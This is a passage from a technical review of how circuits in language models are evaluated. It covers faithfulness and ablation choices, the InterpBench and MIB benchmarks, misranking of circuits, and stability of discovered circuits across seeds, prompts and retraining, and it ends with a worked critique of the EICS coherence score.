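The tests covered six circuits. Two came from transformers that a program had compiled, and these fitted the ideal well. The induction circuit passed the tests for independence and minimality, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed none of the three tests.

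Every head in the IOI circuit passed Wang and colleagues' minimality test, but that test covered whole heads and allowed for redundancy between them. Shi and colleagues cut single edges from the otherwise complete circuit. They could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

The circuits did much better in comparisons with random circuits, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. A random circuit of that size can easily lack an edge that the task needs, so this is good evidence that the researchers had found important parts of the model, but weaker evidence that they had found all of them or excluded the unimportant ones.

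Removing a circuit tests how much the intact model depends on it. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that faithfulness instead measures how much performance the circuit can support, which may differ because other components can compensate. The paper adds a measure called kill, which reaches 1 when removing the circuit does as much damage as patching every component under study. *Circuit Condensation* reports a similar comparison for IOI. Cutting the edges of a condensed circuit left median accuracy across eight models at 52%, compared with 98% after cutting the same number of random edges. Only 15% of the circuit's edges mattered when cut alone, which suggests considerable redundancy.

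Removal scores also depend on the ablation method. When Shi and colleagues used values from corrupted prompts, removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit changed the output more than replacing every edge in the model did. This did not happen when they used zeros instead, possibly because replacing every edge with corrupted values produces the model's normal response to the corrupted prompt, while replacing only the circuit mixes signals from two prompts in a way that never occurs when the model runs normally.

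### Models with a known circuit

None of these tests can compare its result with a known correct circuit. No one specified GPT-2's circuit for IOI in advance, so when two methods disagree about it, either could be wrong. Tracr, a tool by Lindner and colleagues (2023), avoids this problem by compiling a short program directly into a transformer's weights, so the researcher knows which components run it. One such program computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x.

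Even in compiled models, the right circuit depends on the ablation. In the compiled model that counts x's, an edge from the input to an attention head carries only each token's position. Positions are the same in every text, so swapping in the value from another text (resampling) changes nothing, and the edge looks unnecessary. Replacing the value with zeros removes the position and breaks the program. Conmy and colleagues had scored their algorithm, ACDC, against the circuit needed under zero ablation, which explains why it did poorly on compiled models when it used values from corrupted prompts. Miller and colleagues scored ACDC and two other methods against the circuit needed under resampling, and all three recovered it perfectly.

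Compiled weights are unusually sparse, so success on them may not carry over to trained models. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained networks to follow a chosen circuit. The researchers swapped an intermediate value in the program between two inputs, made the same swap in the matching part of the network, and trained the network to produce the altered program's output. In a stricter version, they also swapped values in parts of the network outside the circuit and trained it so that these swaps had no effect.

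*InterpBench* contains 85 such transformers based on Tracr programs and one based on a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Training continued until each network passed both kinds of swap on 100% of the validation data. The IOI model has 24 attention heads, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small. The correct circuit is therefore known for each model, but the models are somewhat less realistic, because training on ordinary text does not require a model to keep unrelated parts from interfering.

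### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers also need a common test on ordinary models. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which fixes the prompts, models and ablation. Its section on circuits covers IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. It includes only pairs of model and task in which the model answers at least 75% of the questions correctly.

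An entrant submits nine circuits for each combination, with size limits ranging from 0.1% to 50% of the model. The benchmark plots each circuit's faithfulness against its size and summarizes the curve with two numbers. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, where higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, where 0 is best. Suppose faithfulness is 0.5 over half the range of sizes and 1.5 over the other half. The CPR is then 1 even though no circuit matches the model, while the CMD is 0.5. CPR rises with task performance even when a circuit outperforms the model, so CMD is closer to a test of whether the circuit explains the model.

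*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for eight new methods from three teams. The table gives CMD for some leading methods and baselines, as of November 2025. The last column gives AUROC for an InterpBench model with a known circuit. AUROC here is the chance that a method ranks a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge outside it, so higher is better.

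| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Llama-3.1 | Colour questions, Llama-3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 | Known circuit (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| EAP, averages | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| EAP, corrupted prompts | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
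| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | not reported | not reported |

The method by Nikankin and colleagues had especially strong CMD scores overall. It discards edges that help on some samples and hurt on others, then chooses the circuit by solving an optimisation problem. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores from four search methods and achieved the best CPR on several tasks. Their circuits reached a CPR of 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small, which is only possible if many of them scored much higher than the full model.

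The good methods now score almost the same on IOI but still differ on the science questions. Methods rank differently when tested against the known circuit in the InterpBench model. EAP with averages matched GPT-2 small far less closely than EAP-IG on inputs did, with a CMD of 0.29 against 0.03, but it was better at identifying the true edges in the InterpBench model. These results come from different models, so they don't prove that either score is misleading. They do mean that a low CMD on an ordinary model doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right edges.

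*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that these benchmarks all evaluate where a circuit is. None tests explanations of what its components do, so the paper builds a new benchmark for that on InterpBench.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Better search methods help only if researchers can tell which circuit is better. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether researchers can use faithfulness scores to do this. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size, so neither had the advantage of keeping more of the model.

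Geng and colleagues measured each circuit's faithfulness as the negative KL divergence on 100 prompts. They then used 100 new prompts to measure how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model, including when the model was wrong. On Greater-Than, they instead counted how often the circuit chose a valid year. If one circuit matches 95% of the model's answers with a KL divergence of 0.30, and another matches 90% with a divergence of 0.25, the second scores higher on faithfulness even though it reproduces the behaviour less well. Geng and colleagues call this a misranking.

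They first worked without a search algorithm. They took published circuits for four tasks in ordinary language models and known circuits for ten tasks in InterpBench, then swapped between one component and 75% of the components for others from outside the circuit. Faithfulness measured with resampling misranked 4.4 to 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits in the ordinary models. This rate could depend heavily on the choice of ablation. On Greater-Than, it rose from 4.4% with resampling to 53.4% with zeros, which means the worse circuit scored higher more often than the better one. The circuits wrongly ranked higher were valid 25.5 percentage points less often, on average, than the circuits they were ranked above.

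Zero ablation sometimes ranked circuits more accurately than mean ablation. On IOI, when one circuit in the pair was the published one, mean ablation misranked 33.9% of pairs and zero ablation misranked 3.9%. Researchers therefore can't avoid misranking just by ruling out one kind of ablation.

Geng and colleagues then ran four search methods 30 times on each task with different random seeds, and compared circuits from the same method. Edge-SP, like Edge Pruning, learns a mask over the edges. For the four tasks in ordinary models, the table shows the percentage of pairs that faithfulness misranked, then the average loss in held-out performance for those pairs, in percentage points.

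| Search method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9%; 1.8 | 23.1%; 2.6 | 44.1%; 4.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4%; 1.1 | 46.2%; 1.5 | 37.6%; 1.4 |
| ACDC | 20.6%; 0.9 | 25.2%; 1.3 | 39.9%; 1.4 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2%; 2.0 | 18.8%; 4.3 | 42.9%; 11.8 |

With resampling, choosing between circuits by faithfulness led to the wrong choice in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs, but the loss was usually small. With 100 held-out prompts, a gap of one percentage point is about one prompt, so some of these reversals might disappear on a new sample. KL divergence and matching answers also measure different things, and some disagreement is inevitable when two circuits are almost equally good. The large losses with zero ablation are harder to explain this way.

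Changing the metric did not solve the problem. With resampling, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of the pairs, a similar score based on probabilities misranked 17.6%, and logit difference misranked 16.4%. Across the three ablations, all three metrics gave the same wrong ranking in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, although following that ranking lost five points or more in only 144 of them.

In the held-out test, the published IOI circuit matched 99% of the model's answers, but the published circuit for Python documentation matched only 34%. Shi and colleagues had found that the Python circuit passed their minimality test. A circuit can therefore have no obviously useless edges and still fail to reproduce most of the model's answers.

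### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit normally receive signals from the whole model. A faithfulness test replaces many of those signals, so the components receive inputs they otherwise would not. One circuit may score better than another because the replacements disrupt it less, even if it describes the intact model less accurately.

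To test the explanation, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had misranked on both sets of prompts, each with a gap of at least half a percentage point in held-out performance. They left both circuits unchanged and restored some of the missing signals to their values in the intact model, searching for signals whose restoration made faithfulness prefer the better circuit. They then checked that restoring the same signals worked on the held-out prompts. This reversed the wrong preference in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 in which the original test used resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections they considered was enough.

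The experiment shows that the surrounding signals can determine which circuit ranks higher. It is less clear how much misranking they explain overall, because the search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair and the preference between two similar circuits may be easy to reverse. We would also need to know how often the same procedure could reverse a correct preference. Geng and colleagues treat the restoration as a diagnosis rather than a better score, because the restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not have computed.

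Geng and colleagues' standard, held-out performance, has a related weakness. They measure it by running each circuit with resampled signals, which also distort the circuit's context. A circuit could therefore score better partly because it copes well with resampling. This may also make resampling look better than averages or zeros as a way to measure faithfulness, since only resampling matches how held-out performance is measured. The standard is reasonable, since the known circuits in InterpBench matched 97.3 to 100% of their models' answers, but Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the answers without being the actual mechanism.

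### Good averages and bad cases

All of these scores are averages over prompts. Suppose a circuit has a faithfulness of 1.1 on 90 prompts and 0.1 on another ten. If the model's logit difference is the same on every prompt, the average is exactly 1, even though the circuit fails almost completely on a tenth of the prompts.

Miller and colleagues found this pattern in the IOI circuit. The middle half of its scores on individual prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. These extreme scores probably come from prompts on which the model barely prefers either name, so the calculation divides by a number close to zero. But a few outliers can't explain the wide range in the middle half. They concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many single prompts, and recommended reporting the worst cases too.

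*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, searches for inputs on which published circuits behave differently from the full model. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the results as showing that the IOI circuit can fail systematically on harmless inputs and on certain types of input. Systematic failure is more serious than random error because testing on more prompts would not make it go away.

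Bayat Makou and colleagues report that Franco and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt and found that the circuits fell into families associated with different sentence templates. A single circuit for the whole task may therefore be a compromise that fits some templates better than others. An average can also hide how a circuit performs on prompts the model gets wrong, as Zhang and colleagues found with the hand-made IOI circuit.

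Worst-case testing brings circuit evaluation closer to the individual input, but it still looks for failures of the explanation rather than of the model.

### What a perfect score would leave open

A circuit can be faithful to a transformer that gives wrong answers. Suppose a programmer wants to compute the proportion of x's in a text, both small and capital, but forgets the capitals and then compiles the program into a transformer with Tracr. The programmer knows the resulting circuit exactly. It would reproduce the transformer's output on every text, so its faithfulness score would be perfect even in the worst case. The transformer would still give the wrong proportion for any text with a capital X.

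One benefit of having the right explanation is that someone who reads the program might notice the mistake. But they would have to compare the program with the task, and none of these tests includes that comparison.

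## Repeat-run studies: would the same circuit be found again?

Geng and colleagues had rival circuits to compare because the same search gave a different result when run with another random seed. A faithfulness score describes only one circuit, so it doesn't show what another run would find. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that a discovered circuit is a statistical estimate. Like an opinion poll result, it needs a margin of error because another sample would give a somewhat different answer.

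A circuit search estimates each edge's average effect over all prompts in the task. The result can vary because the search uses only a sample of those prompts, usually approximates the effects with gradients, and then keeps only the edges that score above a cut-off.

### Measuring the overlap

Most repeat-run studies compare circuits using the Jaccard index:

**J = number of edges in both circuits / number of edges in either circuit**

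Suppose two circuits have 100 edges each and share 72 of them. Together they contain 128 different edges, so their Jaccard index, J, is 72/128, or 0.56. If they shared 88 edges, J would be 88/112, or 0.79. The index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edges in common. Two random sets of 100 from GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges would usually share none, so even a fairly low value can be far above chance.

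### New samples, new wording and new settings

Méloux and colleagues first measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on every IOI prompt in their dataset, without using gradients. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half its mean. When they estimated the effects with edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

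Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but the cut-off can magnify what remains. Suppose two edges have true average effects of 1.00 and 0.95, and the circuit has room for only one. If each effect has a standard deviation of 1 and the search uses 100 prompts, each average has a standard error of 0.1. With independent errors, the search would pick the weaker edge about 36% of the time.

To see how much whole circuits change, they repeated EAP-IG searches for IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. One set of searches used bootstrap samples, drawn at random from the original dataset with repeats allowed. Others used newly generated datasets or reworded prompts. The table gives the average overlap between circuits and the share of prompts on which a circuit's answer differed from the model's.

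| What changed between searches | Average overlap (J) | Different answer from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample of the same data | 0.561 | 44% |
| Newly generated dataset | 0.790 | 30% |
| Reworded prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Resampling old data changed the circuits more than generating new data did, which is odd. Méloux and colleagues infer that the general mechanism is more robust than its individual edges. But a bootstrap should show about as much sampling noise as new datasets of the same size, so part of the gap may come from how the datasets were built. The row for reworded prompts also isn't directly comparable with the others, because it leaves out subject–verb agreement.

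Circuits varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, and instruction tuning made little difference. In GPT-2 small, the overlaps between circuits from different runs sometimes clustered around several values, as if the search were switching between a few distinct circuits.

Changing the settings could have a larger effect than changing the data. On Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one version of EAP-IG found a circuit of 28 edges. A second version, which took the median of the scores instead of their sum and replaced activations with values from corrupted prompts instead of averages, found a circuit of 10 edges. The overlap was 0.086, or three shared edges out of 35. The difference in size explains some of this, since the overlap could not have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained the smaller. But the two circuits were about equally good, and each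 disagreed with the model on about a fifth of the prompts.

The overlap was even lower, at 0.071, for IOI in the same model, where circuits of nine and six edges shared only one edge. Those circuits gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts. Their instability is a good reason to distrust them, but we can infer little from it about circuits that do match the model.

The overlap between circuits depends partly on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Méloux and colleagues also corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings, with amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, the overlap was most erratic at an amplitude of about 0.2. The researchers recommend that anyone who publishes a circuit also report its average overlap under bootstrapping and how it changes under other settings. They acknowledge that their measure counts all edges equally, so changes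 among minor edges could hide a stable core of important ones.

### Several valid explanations of one network

More prompts would reduce sampling noise, but they would not help choose between circuits that explained the model equally well. For example, a network that computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of A and B is true, might compute "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". Both procedures give the same output on all four possible inputs, so only experiments on the network's internal values could distinguish them, and even those might be inconclusive.

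Méloux, Maniu, Portet and Peyrard examined this problem in an earlier paper, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). According to a summary by Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux's team trained small networks on Boolean functions like this one and enumerated every explanation that met the field's usual criteria. They used two approaches, either finding a circuit and then interpreting it, or proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. A single network could have many circuits that made no errors, each circuit could have many interpretations, and many algorithms could fit the network's internal values. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network.

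The exhaustive count shows that two searches can reach different explanations without either being wrong. Such a count is feasible only for very small networks, so it doesn't show how many explanations a language model's behaviour has.

### Where the variation comes from

Wu and colleagues separate the instability by cause. Some of the change under resampling comes from the estimator, and better scoring, such as their CEAP method, can reduce that part.

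Rewording the prompts is a harder problem, because it can change which circuit is found. In one study, researchers took 1,000 prompts for one task, written in several templates, and searched for a circuit on each prompt separately. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Circuits for IOI and Greater-Than also differed between templates, in both GPT-2 small and a small Pythia model.

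This looks much worse than the overlap of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found for reworded prompts, but they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. Averaging can produce similar circuits each time even if no single prompt uses the whole averaged circuit.

Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, since people can phrase a task in countless ways. They also tested models trained to have mostly zero weights, hoping these would use the same circuit for every template. As the models became sparser, overlap rose between templates, but it also rose between different tasks. Each component may therefore simply have been used for more tasks.

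They are less worried about the extreme faithfulness scores that single prompts can produce. In their data, these scores also come mostly from dividing by a number close to zero, and the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts.

These template results concern input consistency, which is whether the model uses the same circuit across the inputs of one task. Sun has proposed a measure of this. Discovery stability is whether a repeated search returns the same circuit. A search could be stable even if the model used a different circuit for each of two templates, because a search on an even mixture of the templates could return the same blend of the two circuits every time.

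### Testing a circuit on another version of the task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately created such a blend by combining addition problems with entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and must then name the contents of one box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A search on an equal mixture of the two tasks produced one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding.

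Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 28% appeared in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit and its high scores could easily have mistaken it for a single mechanism.

Rai and colleagues then asked whether ordinary tasks contain hidden mixtures of this kind. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. For example, an IOI sentence might have three people instead of two, or letters instead of names. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant, keeping 5% of the model's edges, and tested each circuit on the other variants. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer to another variant if it scored lower there than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain.

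| Task and model | Transfer in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Entity binding, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition, Llama-3.1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence, all three models | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The first row is striking because IOI in GPT-2 small is the field's standard example. No two variants had circuits that each worked on the other variant's sentences, so "the IOI circuit" in that model depends on which sentences the researcher chose.

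A failure in this test can be small, since it only has to exceed the noise, but some were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the strongest evidence of separate mechanisms. Where transfer worked in only one direction, one mechanism may contain the other, or the two may partly overlap.

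Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which edges matter on each, then searching for a circuit within each group. For all seven pairs that failed in both directions, the grouping largely separated the variants, although the researchers had set the number of groups. The resulting circuits showed a clear division of labour in four of the seven. For the remaining pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones.

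### Different edges, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion by varying only how common the words were. Their main task was to copy a sequence. The model sees five words, a target word and ten distracting words, and has to produce the target when the first five words appear again. The rule is the same whether the words are rare or common. In each of five Pythia models, they ran ACDC three times on each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, producing 75 circuits.

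Judged by their edges, the circuits seemed to specialise only slightly by frequency band. In every model, two circuits from the same band overlapped more than two from different bands, and the gap was too consistent to be chance. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, so most of the disagreement between circuits appeared even when the band stayed the same.

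They then tested the edges that appeared in only one band's circuit and found that these raised accuracy on the other bands by 81 to 97% as much as on their own band. In the four larger models, the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Repeated searches within one band gave similar results. In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of edges appeared in all three searches, yet each circuit performed about as well on the other searches' test data as on its own.

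The researchers found further evidence by copying the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output matched the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time. They call the pattern phantom specialization because the circuits look different but the computation appears to be the same.

A test that never finds a difference would also produce this result, so they tried the procedure where a difference was known to exist. They trained small transformers to use one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. One rule was to copy the answer from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six models, ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Circuits from repeated searches for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211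 for circuits from different rules, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are as distinct as these.

The main pattern also held for subject–verb agreement. But Bayat Makou and colleagues did not look for specialisation at particular token positions or among features within a component, so the frequency bands might still differ there.

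### Where the two studies agree and where they clash

Both studies give reasons not to infer separate mechanisms from low overlap. Rai and colleagues found a median overlap of 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one direction and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both, so overlap did not predict which pairs would work both ways. Both studies also rely on testing each circuit on the other condition's prompts. By that standard, the near-zero overlap that Wu and colleagues found between templates is suggestive but incomplete evidence of different computations. In one case that also suggests different computations, they patched a circuit found on one prompt to encourage plural verbs on another, and the model favoured singular verbs instead.

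Researchers disagree about what imperfect transfer means. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on the two bands of rarer words were 92.1% accurate on the two bands of more common words, but circuits found on the common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. Rai and colleagues' test would probably class this as one-way transfer, which they would count as possible evidence of different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words kept more edges. Differences in size can't explain the one-way transfers in Rai and colleagues' data, because they gave every circuit in a model the same number of edges. Even so, a harder variant might need more of the same mechanism than an easier one, rather than a different one.

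Both conclusions can be right, because the studies changed different things. Replacing common words with rare ones doesn't change the steps of a copying task, but adding a third person to an IOI sentence may require an extra step. The evidence supports one mechanism across word frequencies in these Pythia models, and several mechanisms for at least some variants of IOI and entity binding.

### Training the model again

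All of these studies search a fixed set of trained models. Training the same design again from a different random start produces new weights, and the circuit may no longer be in the same place. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured to what extent attention heads reappear across training runs. They used 26 designs with 2 to 12 layers, training each smaller design 50 times and each 12-layer design, the size of GPT-2 small, five times.

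Head 3 in one run need not correspond to head 3 in another, so the researchers had to match the heads. They gave two models the same 100 prompts and recorded how much each head attended to each position. They compared each head in the first model with every head in the same layer of the second, using cosine similarity, and kept the highest score. A head's stability is the average of these highest scores over all the other runs.

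Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In an 8-layer model, average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. The dip was deeper in models with more layers, and stability fell as prompts got longer. Middle-layer heads also resembled their neighbours the least, which would make a close match harder to find. Taking the best match raises every head's stability score, since the highest of eight similarities will be fairly high even if none of the heads does the same job. The measure compares only where heads attend, not what they copy.

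Bali and colleagues also removed heads one at a time to measure how much the model's predictions got worse. In deeper layers, removing unstable heads tended to worsen predictions more than removing stable ones, but the correlations were small and noisy. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for circuit analysis, because the components that matter most would be the least likely to reappear.

Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly throughout training, made heads clearly more stable in the deeper models and barely changed how well those models predicted text. Heads with larger query weights had tended to be less stable, so weight decay plausibly helped by limiting weight growth.

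The residual stream was more stable across runs than the heads that write to it, but the researchers used a different similarity measure for the stream, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Different sets of heads could be producing similar vectors in the stream. This would fit Xu's finding that one small model, trained six times, learned the same task with different heads.

### Voting on each component

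Because single searches are noisy, Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select. *Certified Circuits*, a 2026 ICML paper, derives a mathematical guarantee from this kind of vote. The method runs an existing search many times on random subsets of the data and counts how often each component enters the circuit. It includes a component if the vote is clearly in favour, excludes it if the vote is clearly against, and abstains if the vote is too close.

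A simple version of the mathematics shows why a clear vote can support a guarantee. Suppose each subset keeps any given example with probability q, and someone replaces r of the examples in the dataset. A subset leaves out all r of them with probability (1 − q)^r, and the search then sees exactly what it would have seen before. The replacement can therefore change a component's share of the vote by at most

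**1 − (1 − q)^r**

With q = 0.1 and r = 3, the limit is 0.271. A component with 80% of the vote would keep at least 52.9%, so it would still have a majority after any three examples were replaced. A component with 55% might lose its majority after a single replacement, so the method should abstain. In practice, a researcher estimates the vote from a limited number of subsets, so the guarantee holds at a chosen confidence level.

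The guarantee covers the decision to include or exclude a component under a limited number of changes to the dataset. It applies to the circuit that results from the vote, not to the circuit from any single search. It doesn't extend to a different search method, another kind of ablation, a retrained model or a larger change in the prompts. If every example uses one sentence template, the vote may be almost unanimous for a circuit that fails on a different template. A component can also win every vote because the search has the same bias each time, so certification doesn't establish that the circuit is faithful, let alone that the model's answers are correct.

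### Why a health metric needs a stable circuit

Discovery stability is a property of a search method applied to a particular model and dataset, and it limits what we can conclude from a score computed on a circuit. Suppose a health metric measures how well the parts of a circuit agree on each prompt, and two searches return equally faithful circuits with few edges in common. On the same prompt, the metric might be 0.9 for one circuit and 0.5 for the other. The model's behavior is identical in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the search, and the score is arbitrary if the choice of circuit is.

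Researchers could choose one circuit, even arbitrarily, and show by experiment that its score falls when the model makes mistakes. The score would then be a useful warning for that model, but a low score would not show that the task's mechanism had failed, and another team that repeated the search could not assume that the same threshold would work. A direct check is to repeat the search many times, compute the score on each resulting circuit, and see whether the same prompts score low each time.

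## A proposed coherence score and proofs of accuracy

Krasnovsky's Effective-Information Consistency Score (EICS), a health metric of this kind, scores a previously identified circuit from 0 to just under 1 on each prompt. Krasnovsky interprets a high score as a sign that the circuit is working coherently and that its answer is probably trustworthy. He concedes that the score is only as meaningful as the circuit it is computed from.

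### What goes into the score

The score combines three mathematical ideas.

A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. If a component computes 3a + 2b, its output rises by 3 for each unit increase in a and by 2 for each unit increase in b, so its Jacobian is (3, 2). For a nonlinear component, the rates depend on the current input values, and the Jacobian describes only small changes around them. The Jacobian extends the gradient, which gives the rates of change for one number such as the logit difference, to components with many outputs.

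A sheaf is a way to check whether values in different places agree. Each node in a graph can have its own kind of value, and each edge has a rule for translating between the values it connects. Suppose two people measure the same table, and one gets 2 metres while the other gets 6.5 feet. Multiplying by 3.28 converts the first measurement to 6.56 feet, so the two disagree by 0.06 feet. In Krasnovsky's sheaf, the nodes are the circuit's components, the values are their activations, and the translation rules are the Jacobians.

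Effective information measures how much can be learned about random changes to a system's input from its output. It is zero if the output doesn't depend on the input. Measuring it properly requires changing the input many times, so Krasnovsky estimates it from the Jacobian instead.

### From the ingredients to one number

The first half of the score is the inconsistency, C. For every edge from a component u to a component v, multiply u's activation by the Jacobian and compare the result with v's actual activation:

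**C = √(Σ‖J·aᵤ − aᵥ‖²) / √(Σ(‖aᵤ‖² + ‖aᵥ‖²))**

Both sums run over the circuit's edges. If u is 2 and the Jacobian is 3, the predicted value for v is 6. If v is actually 5, the residual is 1 and C is 1/√29, or about 0.19. C would be zero if v were 6.

The second half estimates effective information:

**EI(J) = ½ log det(I + αJᵀJ)**

For a component with one input and one output, this is ½ log(1 + αg²), where the gain g is the factor by which the component multiplies a small change in its input. For vectors, the determinant combines this quantity over all independent input directions. α is the assumed ratio of the variance of the input changes to that of the noise.

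Krasnovsky then subtracts the components' separate totals from the figure for the whole circuit. He calls the difference causal emergence, meaning that the circuit as a whole carries more information than its parts. He sets negative values to zero and divides by the figure for the whole circuit:

**E = max(0, EI(whole) − Σ EI(component)) / EI(whole)**

**EICS = E / (1 + C)**

An emergence of 0.6 and an inconsistency of 0.2 would give a score of 0.5. If the inconsistency rose to 1, the score would fall to 0.3.

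Krasnovsky calls the method single-pass because it needs only one run of the model on one prompt, plus some calculations with the Jacobians. He estimates that the extra computation is 2 to 6 times that of an ordinary run in a fast, approximate mode, and 5 to 15 times in an exact mode. That would be practical for occasional checks, but these figures are estimates, not timings on a language model.

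### The missing test

Krasnovsky proposes testing the score on factual questions. Researchers would trace a fact-retrieval circuit and compute the score for a set of questions with verifiable answers and a set of prompts designed to cause hallucinations. He expects higher scores on the first set. Researchers would also include the model's output probabilities in the comparison and test each half of the score separately.

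These comparisons are sensible, but the two sets could differ in wording, topic or difficulty as well as in whether the model answers correctly. A score that measured only how unusual the wording was might separate them perfectly. A better test would compare right and wrong answers to the same kind of question.

The preprint defers all tests on language models. Krasnovsky published a journal version in the *Russian Digital Libraries Journal* in December 2025. Its abstract no longer says that these tests are deferred, but the only analysis it mentions is still a toy example. Two papers from 2026 cite the score without testing it. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) studies a different kind of uncertainty, about which edges of an attribution graph survive when a researcher changes the pruning settings. *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning* (Grant and Wang, 2026) lists the score among the closest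 concurrent work to its own use of sheaves. There seems to be no published test of the score on a language model.

### Checking the inconsistency term with small numbers

The definitions can still be checked by hand. This report's own calculations, below, apply Krasnovsky's formulas to tiny invented circuits in which it is clear what the components are doing.

Suppose a component adds two inputs of 1 and outputs 2. Each edge has a Jacobian of 1, so each predicts an output of 1 and leaves a residual of 1. The inconsistency is √2/√10, or about 0.45, even though the sum is correct. The table gives the inconsistency for other correct sums.

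| Inputs | Output | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 0.45 |
| Ten inputs of 1 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 3 and −1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 1 and −1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The term responds to conflict, since 1 and −1 score worse than 1 and 1. But it also rises with the number of inputs, so ten inputs that agree look less consistent than the conflicting inputs 3 and −1. The residual stream adds up the outputs of earlier components, so almost every component in a transformer has many inputs. Conflict also isn't always a fault. In the IOI circuit, the negative name movers lower the right answer's logit even when the model gets it right.

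The problem is that the quantities compared along the edges are not supposed to match. They are like one input to a sum and the total, rather than two measurements of the same table, which should agree.

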